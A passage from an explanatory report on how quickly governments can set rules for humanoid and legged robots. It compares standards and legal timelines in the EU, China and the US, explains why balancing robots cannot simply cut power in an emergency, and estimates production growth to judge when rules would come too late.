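| Chinese ethics standard for humanoids | 2 December 2026 | mid-2028 at the earliest | at least 18 months |
| ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance | May 2025 | about May 2028 | 3 years |
| US Remote ID rule for drones (older) | 31 December 2019 | 16 March 2024 | 4 years 2 months |
| ISO/TS 15066, for robots working beside people (older) | by July 2011 | February 2016 | at least 4 years 7 months |
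| EU Machinery Regulation | 21 April 2021 | 20 January 2027 | 5 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for products | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | May 2014 | no treaty in force | over 12 years |

The first two intervals understate the work involved because officials had to investigate and draft before they announced anything, and outsiders can't see how long that took. In the slow cases, much of the same work happened in public.

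### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

Factory machines have a red button that cuts the power, and brakes then hold a robot arm's joints in place. Aaron Prather, who chairs a study group on humanoids at the engineering organisation IEEE, says in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that the button doesn't really work for a humanoid, because without power it can fall, which can be more dangerous than letting it carry on.

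A rough calculation shows how quickly a humanoid falls. Treat the robot as a weight on top of a stiff pole of height h, leaning by a small angle θ₀ when the power goes. After t seconds the lean is about

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / √(h/g))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. If the weight is one metre up, √(h/g) is about 0.32 seconds, and a lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in roughly 1.1 seconds. Locking the joints wouldn't help, since a robot with locked joints topples like a plank.

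A humanoid needs power to stop safely. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told the magazine that the robot needs some time to get into a safe state. Its humanoid, Digit, could slow down when a person comes too close, or put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. This only works if the battery, computer and motors are still working. Digit once collapsed face first onto a concrete floor at a trade fair after moving boxes without trouble for some time. Designers therefore also have to plan for sudden failures, perhaps with a backup power supply or by keeping people out of range.

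The time a robot takes to stop also determines how close people can be. ISO, the international standards organisation, assumes in its rules for arms near people that someone may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Leaving out sensor errors, the minimum distance is

D = 1.6T + d

where T is the time in seconds from detecting the person to reaching a safe state, and d is how far the robot moves or falls towards the person in that time. For an arm that stops within half a second, the first term is 0.8 metres. If a humanoid needed three seconds to put down a box and kneel, it would be 4.8 metres, already more than the three metres that Brooks advises people to keep. Few warehouse aisles have that much room to spare.

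The older standards don't cover balancing robots that move around factories. The ISO proposal for a new standard explains that ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, doesn't deal with the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless trucks leaves out machines that have to balance, and the one for service robots leaves out factories. The proposal adds that balancing robots were already in use.

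The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. This avoids having to define a humanoid, and the same rules will apply to Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot and two-legged Atlas. Federico Vicentini, head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, leads the ISO working group. He told t3n that the group wants to standardise the goal and let designers decide how to reach it. It makes sense for robot makers to help write the rules because they know these machines best, but they also have an interest in rules that their current products can pass.

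In a ZDNet Korea report, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said ISO approved the project in May 2025 and gave it 36 months, which she called fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The ISO project record shows that the group had reached the working-draft stage by June 2025. A committee draft was under review by mid-2026.

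Comparable rules for homes will take longer. According to ISO's description, the draft covers only workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and it leaves safety in specific applications to a second part that a group will develop separately. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also excludes places with public access (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, does cover homes, but a company selling a small humanoid to families can't rely on the draft, which deals with balancing in the most detail.

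### What European law requires

European law already has general rules on how machines must stop in an emergency. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which applies until January 2027, requires an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it, keeps that requirement. A humanoid that kneels before switching off, rather than dropping onto a worker, would fit this wording well.

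The law doesn't specify how long kneeling may take or how to test it. Manufacturers normally get such details from standards, but the law applies from 20 January 2027, and ISO 25785-1, the international standard being written for balancing robots, is due around May 2028. For about 16 months, makers of these robots will have to show that they comply before the standard is finished.

Some of the regulation's other requirements matter for learned controllers:

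- An outside body must assess parts that perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before anyone sells it.
- Manufacturers must protect safety software against tampering and keep a record of changes to it.
- Anyone who modifies a machine in a way that its manufacturer didn't plan, and so creates a risk that needs new protective measures, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A change to the software alone can be enough.

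The last rule could apply to a customer who installs another company's model on a humanoid. It might not apply to a manufacturer that teaches its robots new skills every month, because the manufacturer can argue that it planned those updates. That is a weakness if one update can give many robot bodies an ability that nobody has tested in them.

The European Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act on the same day in April 2021. The Machinery Regulation became law a little over two years later, in June 2023, and manufacturers then got another three and a half years to prepare. Most of the time between the proposal and the date the rules apply was therefore a transition period. Lawmakers could have made that period shorter, but machine builders would have had less time to redesign their products.

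The AI Act's rules for AI in products that already need a safety assessment were due to apply in August 2027, but Liu notes that the amended text moves them to 2 August 2028. The requirements include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most industrial robots will instead get their AI rules through the Machinery Regulation, because the EU no longer requires them to be assessed under both laws. A companion robot that legally counts as a toy could still come directly under the AI Act.

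### China's standards and export licences

China has announced many standards for humanoids, but most of them don't exist yet. In February 2026 it published a standard system that, according to Liu, sets priorities in six areas but doesn't require regular reports on where robots work. A draft guideline followed in August. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the industry ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would include methods for grading what a humanoid can do and rules for assigning each robot a unique identifying code.

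Identifiers would be useful outside China if other countries accepted them. A regulator could use a number that stayed with each robot through resale to find every robot with a faulty joint, or to identify the owner of one that had hurt somebody. Grading could matter even more, because legislators could base rules on a robot's grade instead of its shape.

The most widely reported proposal came on 2 December 2026, when a Chinese ministry announced plans for nine mandatory standards. One would cover ethics and others electrical and mechanical safety, according to 周 and 张 (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The public can comment on the plans from 3 to 9 December. The ministry has only proposed to write the standards, although HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* describes the proposal as draft rules. Each standard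 would take 18 months to develop, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). Even if the ministry approved the projects immediately, the standards would not be ready until around June 2028, and manufacturers might then get time to adapt.

The plan for the ethics standard is still fairly specific. As Global Times (2026) summarises it, a robot would have to make clear that it is a robot whenever it is switched on, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. They could turn off its emotional mode with one touch. Manufacturers would have to encrypt biometric data, delete personal data within set periods and make each robot's identifier tamper-proof. When a robot was scrapped, all its data would have to be permanently erased.

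Some of this would be easy to check, since an inspector can press the button and see whether the emotional mode stops. A ban on encouraging emotional dependence is harder to check, because two people can use the same robot and only one become dependent on it. The ministry says that Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the standard, so manufacturers will probably find it practical to meet. It is unclear whether these three companies would accept a strict test for dependence.

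China's export licences are much further along. The commerce ministry and customs authority announced them on 30 November 2026, and they take effect on 29 December. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reproduces the text. A robot on feet needs a licence if it meets any one of several criteria:

- It weighs at least 80 kilograms with its battery under its rated load, or 65 kilograms without the battery.
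- It works reliably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below.
- It can communicate by radio or satellite.
- It can reach 20 kilometres per hour, travel 15 kilometres, jump 60 centimetres or climb over a 30-centimetre obstacle.

The limits on movement are higher for robots with wheels on their legs. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined into a controlled machine, so most humanoids can be exported without a licence. But the controls on software and technology apply to all types of legged robot. The controlled items include operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and the technology for dexterous hands. A Chinese company could apparently sell a humanoid abroad without a licence but need one to export the software used to train the robot.

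Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry is imposing the controls because such robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The licences might slow foreign armies and give China some leverage over foreign robot companies, but they don't make robots safer for the people near them.

### American limits on foreign-made robots

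On 27 July 2026, a group of US government agencies sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, a formal finding that robots made abroad are an unacceptable security risk. The next day the FCC (2026) added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of risky equipment, whatever the nationality of the company that makes them. People often describe this as a ban on Chinese robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the measure names no country but is widely understood to target China.

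A telecommunications regulator can do this because nearly every product that gives off radio energy needs its authorisation before sale, and equipment on the list can't get one. The listing therefore keeps out new models, but companies can still import and sell models that were already authorised, and people can keep the robots they own, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. For example, a Chinese humanoid with an older authorisation can still be sold, while a new German one would need an exemption.

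Only the Department of War can grant exemptions for robots. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028 and include a dated plan for moving production to the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). By late October, seven robot companies had received exemptions. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists, among others, a floor cleaner from Matic Robots and a whole class of automated vehicles from the South Korean company T-Robotics.

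According to the finding, foreign actors could spy through robots or take control of them remotely. The RAND researchers have a similar fear. But the remedy depends on where a robot is made, so an American-made robot with the same security flaw can still be authorised unless it contains certain parts from companies on the list. No robot has to pass a test of whether hackers can take it over. A plan to open a factory in Ohio addresses the worry about supply chains but gives little information about the software.

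The listing has also caused difficulties for owners. A manufacturer that wants to change the hardware of an older model may need a waiver. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in early November, while it was still working on permanent rules. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) mentions a one-year waiver for Intel to keep using and servicing automated vehicles in its chip factories. Both are small examples of lock-in, since a regulator had to make exceptions for machines already in use.

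The other American measure hasn't limited anything so far. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation, *ADJUSTING IMPORTS OF ROBOTICS, INDUSTRIAL MACHINERY, AND THEIR PARTS AND COMPONENTS* (2026). In it he found that the imports threaten national security but ordered trade talks instead of tariffs, as Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) explains. The negotiators have 180 days to report back, until late April 2027, and tariffs remain possible after that.

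### Talks on autonomous weapons

Countries first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. A formal group of experts began meeting in 2017. In 2019, countries endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

In 2023 the member countries asked the group to work out what an agreement might contain, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, but a protocol under the convention still can't be adopted if any member objects.

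A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 countries have accepted it. Even if delegates agreed on one for autonomous weapons in November, it couldn't apply before the middle of 2027.

### Drones that identify themselves and arms that touch people

Two finished rules give a better idea of how long the ordinary process takes. The first is Remote ID, the American requirement that drones broadcast their identity and location. In July 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to help develop standards for it. The FAA published its proposal on the last day of 2019 and the final rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply and pilots until September 2023, but add-on transmitters were hard to get, so the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024. The process took nearly eight years from Congress's instruction to enforcement.

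The FAA used some of that time to improve the rule. It had first proposed that drones send their position over the internet as well as broadcast it, which would have been a problem in places without a connection. It dropped the internet requirement after objections.

Americans had registered about 1.7 million drones by the end of 2020, but an electronic identification rule could still cover them because owners could attach a small transmitter to an old drone. A similar rule for humanoids might be just as easy to add later. A rule requiring robots to stop safely would be harder to add, because a software update can make a robot kneel but can't give it a backup battery or stronger knees.

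The second precedent is ISO/TS 15066, a specification for "cobots", robot arms that work beside people without a fence. Cobots have been on sale since 2008. ISO's 2011 standard for industrial robots referred to the specification as work in progress, but ISO did not publish it until February 2016.

The specification's limits depend on how hard a robot can press on someone before it hurts. Researchers in Mainz, Germany, pressed a device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers and recorded when the pressure became painful. The specification draws on this work to limit steady pressure to 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) on the chest or a hand and 65 newtons on the face. Experiments like these take time, even when rules are politically urgent.

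The limits are harder to meet for a humanoid than for a cobot because a humanoid can fall on someone. According to t3n, Digit weighs about 65 kilograms. If all of that weight rested on someone's chest, it would press with about 640 newtons, more than four times the limit, even if the robot had come down gently. Reducing a cobot's force and speed in software can be enough to meet the limits, but software can't reduce a falling robot's weight.

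### What makes a rule quick

Having an existing legal power seems to speed up rulemaking the most. Neither of the two fastest measures needed a new law. The FCC added a category to a list it already kept under a law signed in 2020, and says it had to do so once it received the finding. China added entries to its list of goods with military uses. The EU, which was slower, had to write two laws.

Experience with earlier listings also helped, because officials could largely reuse the procedure for robots. In December 2025 the FCC listed foreign-made drones in the same way, also one day after a security finding, as Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* describes. The agency added routers in March.

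A security motive isn't enough to make rules quickly without such a procedure. The Section 232 investigation had both a security motive and an existing law, yet it took 13 months and ended in talks. The talks on autonomous weapons, which are entirely a security question, have been the slowest of all. Part of the difference may be that rules take longer when those who must comply also have to agree to them. The FCC's listing falls mainly on foreign factories, while a weapons treaty would restrict the armies of the countries negotiating it.

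Accidents can speed up regulation when officials already have the power to act. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It didn't need a new rule because Cruise already needed its permission to operate. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that the finding behind the American robot listing relied partly on a security flaw, discovered in 2026, that had exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. Officials might well have acted without it, since the drone listing had gone through without a comparable case.

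An official can ban a category of robot in a day, but a technical standard takes longer because it has to settle details such as how far a kneeling robot may lean and how many test falls are enough. If a government started on a mandatory safety standard now, it would finish in mid-2028 on the Chinese timetable or at the end of 2029 on ISO's. A new EU law that took as long as the Machinery Regulation would apply from the autumn of 2032.

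Governments could adopt a quick interim measure. For example, a workplace regulator could require full-size balancing robots to stay behind barriers until they meet ISO 25785-1. That would cost little today, since Digit already works behind walls or laser barriers.

### Whether early rules lasted

The fast American rules needed changing almost at once. The FCC listed foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025, updated the entry on 7 January, and updated it three more times by July. Mondaq's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* describes two early exemptions that were meant to end in January 2027. By July 2026, the exemptions for drones the military had cleared and for those that count as American-made were set to end in January 2028, and toy drones had their own exemption. The rule is still in force, but companies that planned around its first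 version had to revise their plans within weeks.

Slower rules have held up better. In 2025 ISO built the content of TS 15066 into its main standard for industrial robots. The American safety standard for mobile robots in factories dates from 2020, when factories had far fewer of them, and ANSI, the US standards institute, lists it as reaffirmed in 2026. The standard has since gained further parts, including one for companies that use the robots. Remote ID survived a court challenge in 2022. The exception is the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, about three years after it was proposed. By 2026 they had postponed its product rules and removed most machinery from the Act.

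The ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent for early limits on weapons. Countries adopted it in 1995, before any army had used the lasers widely, under the same convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. It took effect in 1998 and still stands. But it was easier to agree on, since armies could give up one narrow kind of weapon without giving up much else.

These are only a handful of rules, so any pattern is tentative. The ones that lasted mostly describe a harm or a result, such as how much pressure hurts a hand or what a drone must broadcast, which stays the same when the machines change. The drone listing depends on where a factory is, and it needed exceptions as soon as officials looked at particular products. By this reasoning, ISO 25785-1 should be one of the more durable rules, because any robot that needs power to stand can fall on someone. Franklin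 points out that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a mistake in the first edition could be corrected by about 2033.

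## How fast robots could be built and how long that leaves for rules

A rule that takes three years to write is quick enough if humanoid robots stay rare until 2030, but not if companies are making a million a year by 2028. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume people still run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

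### Output in 2025 and the wartime precedents

Their starting point is production in 2025 and the trend since 2022:

| Body | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

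Humanoid production is growing fastest, but its trend is the least reliable because production started at a few hundred, which is easy to double, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. If the trend continued to 2031, companies would make about 75 million humanoids a year, though Denain and Rivière consider this figure very speculative. They trust the trend more for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security. The cheapest four-legged robots now cost about $1,600.

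To estimate what sudden demand could do, they looked at wars. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly growth factor rose about 2.2 times. For Soviet tanks it rose about 1.4 times. If g is a product's normal growth factor and k is the wartime boost, the new doubling time in months is

12 ln 2 / ln(kg)

Production of four-legged robots grows about 2.3-fold a year, so it doubles about every 10 months. These boosts would cut that to between 5 and 7 months.

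Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robots could be built. Governments at war could redirect whole industries, which would be much harder in peacetime. But robots that could replace a large share of manual labour might attract far more money than tanks did. Synthetic rubber is a reason for caution, because the United States needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with wartime funding.

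### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months with unlimited money, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could instead convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need roughly the floor area of 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, so making a million would need about two. Construction can therefore delay a sudden expansion, but it doesn't limit production to small numbers of robots.

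Most components wouldn't limit how fast robots could be built. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, far more than robots could use. The tightest limit comes from reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

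The design that Denain and Rivière used for their estimate has six planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. World output is about 3 million and 2 million a year respectively, so each type sets the same limit:

3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The real limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. Hands with dozens of small motors could also triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding aggressively. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly surged.

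They then suppose that such a shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. At wartime growth rates, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for limits on factories and reducers, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusually good luck. For four-legged robots, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million. All of these figures are far below the billion humanoids a year that Todd thinks converted car factories could make.

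### What the 2026 figures count

China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. According to *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026), an official said in October that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that an industry body gave the same figure for shipments in the first half of the year.

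Independent counts are about half as high. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. GDN Online (2026) quotes another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100.

Different ways of counting delivered robots could explain part of the twofold difference, but not all of it. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511, and recorded only 5,215 as sold because some customers had not yet formally accepted theirs. The largest gap between these counts is less than 10%.

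The official figure of 40,000 might also be a running total that includes earlier years. Estimates of China's 2025 output range from 12,800, in a report by MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, to about 20,000, in Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* (2026). Another 20,000 or so in the first half of 2026 would bring the total close to 40,000. But Adamas and Global Times both treat the 40,000 as output for the first half alone. If it is a running total, Chinese companies would have to make about 80,000 humanoids in the second half to meet the ministry's forecast, which seems unlikely.

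Sales figures also depend on the definition of a humanoid. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). That count includes humanoids without legs but leaves out consumer and military models.

In the newest count, from early December, IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint found companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter, or about 64,000 a year at that pace.

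Manufacturers' own forecasts need even more caution. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, it shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half and 4,600 in the third quarter. If the forecast covered only humanoids, AgiBot would have to ship more than 25,000 in the last three months to reach the bottom of its range.

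### Who buys humanoids

Most humanoids still don't do the work their makers advertise. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% worked as guides or in customer service, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a very different split, with over 70% in industrial and commercial uses. The two sources may use different categories. For example, TechNode may count a company that rents out dancing robots as a commercial customer.

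Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue and industrial uses about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. Unitree says most non-academic buyers want the robots for show, for instance to attract customers to a shop, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026).

Factories are mostly running trials of humanoid robots. The robotics federation's secretary general said carmakers had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. Wang (2026), an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, estimates in *Humanoid robot production surges* that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use. Most of the projects using them depended on subsidies, strategic investment or ties between suppliers and customers, Wang found.

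The Chinese government wants 10,000 humanoid robots in commercial use by the end of 2026. China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* reports that state-owned companies have orders to test robots in manufacturing, shops and healthcare. The target is only about a tenth of the output the ministry expects this year.

Recent growth has come mostly from places where mistakes do little harm. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's increase to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and one theme-park group expects to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. Counterpoint says factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

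How long there is to set rules depends partly on who buys the robots, because the same number of robots can cause very different amounts of lock-in. A theme park could easily replace its robot guides, but a factory that had rebuilt its production line around a particular humanoid would have much more trouble replacing it.

### How long is left to start a rule

The time left to start a rule is the time until lock-in minus the time the rule takes. If output now is P robots a year, lock-in comes at L robots a year, output doubles every D months and a rule takes R months, the time left is

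W = D log₂(L / P) − R

A negative W means that it is already too late to finish before lock-in.

Nobody has measured the production rate at which lock-in happens, so this estimate assumes a million humanoids a year. That is nearly twice the 542,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A reasonable assumption for current output, at the end of 2026, is 100,000 a year, which is between the 64,000 a year that Counterpoint found for the third quarter and the 120,000 a year that the ministry's figures imply for the second half.

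Output then has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. The table shows how many months that leaves, along with the results for other thresholds:

| Lock-in at | Doubling every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 a year | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 1 million a year | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 million a year | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| 10 million a year | 40 | 60 | 80 |

If lock-in happens at a million robots, a rule that takes three years to make and is started now would be 16 months late with output doubling every six months, and 6 months late with output doubling every nine. If output doubled every year, the government would finish the rule four months before lock-in.

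Being late matters much more when growth is fast. In the six-month case, companies would build almost 4 million humanoids between lock-in and the date the rule applied, compared with about 650,000 in the nine-month case.

If a government's estimate of the lock-in threshold is off by a factor of two, its estimate of the date is off by only one doubling time. Likewise, if companies are making 50,000 humanoids a year instead of 100,000, regulators gain only 6 to 12 months. But a threshold of 300,000 would make a three-year rule late in all three cases, and a threshold of 10 million would make it early in all three.

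How long the rule takes matters at least as much. A standard on China's 18-month timetable would be ready before robot production reaches a million a year in every case, though only just in the fastest. A new European law that took as long as the Machinery Regulation, nearly six years, would miss that point in every case. Work is already under way on ISO 25785-1, the standard for workplace robots that have to keep their balance. If it is ready in May 2028 as planned, it will come about three months before the earliest date in the table for a million a year.

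### Which growth rate to believe

Recent growth is near the fast end. Counterpoint forecasts that more than 50,000 robots will ship in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, which implies that shipments double roughly every seven months.

Most forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects that shipments will grow nearly 95% a year, doubling every 12 to 13 months, to about 510,000 in 2030. Smart Analytics Global also expects about half a million. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 for China alone, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), but leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that manufacturers use themselves. Bank of America's forecast is higher, at 1.2 million by 2030.

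Wang is the most cautious. He doesn't expect humanoids to take off commercially until after 2032, and he projects just over 700,000 shipments for real-world uses in 2035. His reasons include unreliable robots, scarce data and hardware that wears out or runs down too quickly. He also considers the lack of safety standards a barrier to using humanoids near people. If he is right about that, a good standard could speed up sales, and a government that finished its rule early might make lock-in happen sooner.

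On most of these forecasts, a rule that takes three years to make would be ready in time if work started now. But they describe steady market growth, whereas Denain and Rivière ask what would happen after a sudden jump in ability. Their low estimate for 2030, 1.5 million robots a year, is higher than Bank of America's.

A shortage of reducers might slow the fastest cases. If suppliers only double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, they could supply enough for at most a million humanoids a year in 2028 and 2 million in 2030. If humanoid makers could get only half of those reducers, they wouldn't reach a million a year until 2030, however many orders they had. A rule that takes three years to make would then be ready just in time if work on it began now.

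Regulators shouldn't count on the supply of reducers to slow production. In the six-month case, companies would be making 6.4 million humanoids a year by the end of 2029, which would take about 13 times today's supply of reducers. That is within the 10-to-30-fold growth that Denain and Rivière consider plausible in a demand shock, although their estimate is for the end of 2030, a year later. The reducer limit therefore gives governments more time mainly when demand is growing slowly and they need it least.

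### Why there are several windows

A single date for lock-in is useful for arithmetic, but different choices become expensive to change at different times.

Manufacturers fix a robot's hardware when they order the tooling, but they can still change its software after the sale. China's proposed ethics standard has requirements for both. Manufacturers could probably add a one-touch switch for a robot's emotional mode to existing machines with a software update, but a tamper-proof identifier may need a secure chip installed from the start.

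New software rules can be applied to robots already in use only if updates can reach them. A company may go bankrupt, stop supporting an old model, or sell robots to people who never connect them. So one of the most valuable early hardware rules would require robots to accept secure updates and have a permanent identity. This requirement would be cheap to meet now and would make many later rules affordable to comply with.

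Software can become locked in too. MERICS reports that most major Chinese robot companies use chips or development tools from the American company Nvidia. If hundreds of companies build on the same tools, they will all oppose a rule that requires changing those tools.

Supply chains also affect how long governments have to set rules. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. That gives the German and Japanese governments some influence over how others build robots, but they will lose it if Chinese suppliers learn to make equally good screws. Meanwhile, ChinaTalk notes that American university laboratories have few alternatives to affordable Chinese robots. They became dependent while Unitree was still making only a few thousand humanoids a year, so some buyers were locked in long before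 production could reach a million.

The windows also depend on where people use the robots:

- In factories, most robots will not be humanoids for some time. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, mostly conventional machines. A regulator who watched only humanoids would miss nearly all of them. But factory owners are few and easy to find, which makes recalls easier.
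- In homes, the International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect mass adoption in the near or medium term, so lock-in is probably further away. Once it comes, it will be harder to undo, because a recall would have to reach households that may have bought their robots second-hand.
- On roads, the technology already works, but Asterisk points out that it will still take Waymo years to build enough vehicles and get approval for them. Since operators need permission to expand, regulators can set new conditions each time.
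- Armies may have the shortest window. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, production of small piloted drones there grew to over 2 million a year, starting in workshops without purpose-built factories. Neither slow construction nor a shortage of reducers would hold back autonomous versions for long.

Four-legged robots may also reach large numbers before humanoids do. Denain and Rivière expect output of about 500,000 a year by the end of 2027, even without a demand shock. One more doubling at the current rate would bring output to a million a year in late 2028. Rules on patrol and surveillance robots may be more urgent than rules on humanoids, though much of the public debate is about humanoids.

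### When accidents reopen a window

Lock-in makes change expensive but not impossible. A serious accident can persuade governments and the public to pay for a change they had considered too costly. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, although airlines had already built their schedules around it. American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed its software and wiring and airlines could retrain their pilots.

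This is a good argument against treating lock-in as a deadline. If accidents reliably gave governments another chance to set rules, they could wait to see which dangers were real and then address those. They would avoid writing rules against harms that never happen, and they would have public support when they acted.

People have to get hurt first, though, and even then hardware is slow to replace. American regulators recalled about 67 million Takata airbags because their inflators could explode, and carmakers spent more than a decade trying to replace them all. A dangerous joint in several million home robots could be similarly slow to replace.

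Accidents also draw more attention to some harms than others. A robot that crushes someone makes the news, but one that gradually makes its owner more isolated, or records the inside of a home for years, may never cause anything people recognise as an accident. Job losses spread over many companies are just as easy to overlook. If governments don't set rules for harms like these early, they can't rely on an accident to prompt them later.

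Regaining the chance to set rules also takes preparation. California could suspend Cruise's robotaxis quickly because the company needed permits, but a regulator with no register of humanoid robots and no power to order updates would have to start from nothing. Preparing for accidents is therefore a reason to set up registration and reporting early, even for people who want to leave most other rules until later.

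### Signs that a window is closing

Governments can measure several things that would show whether lock-in is getting closer:

- Quarterly output. A million humanoids a year is 250,000 a quarter, about 16 times Counterpoint's latest figure. A review that started automatically at 60,000 a quarter would give roughly two doublings of warning, or 12 to 24 months.
- New capacity. Orders for reducers and new production lines come before the robots do. In China the warning may be only six to nine months. Adamas reports that the carmaker XPeng is already making small trial batches of its humanoid and wants to produce more than 1,000 a month by the end of 2026.
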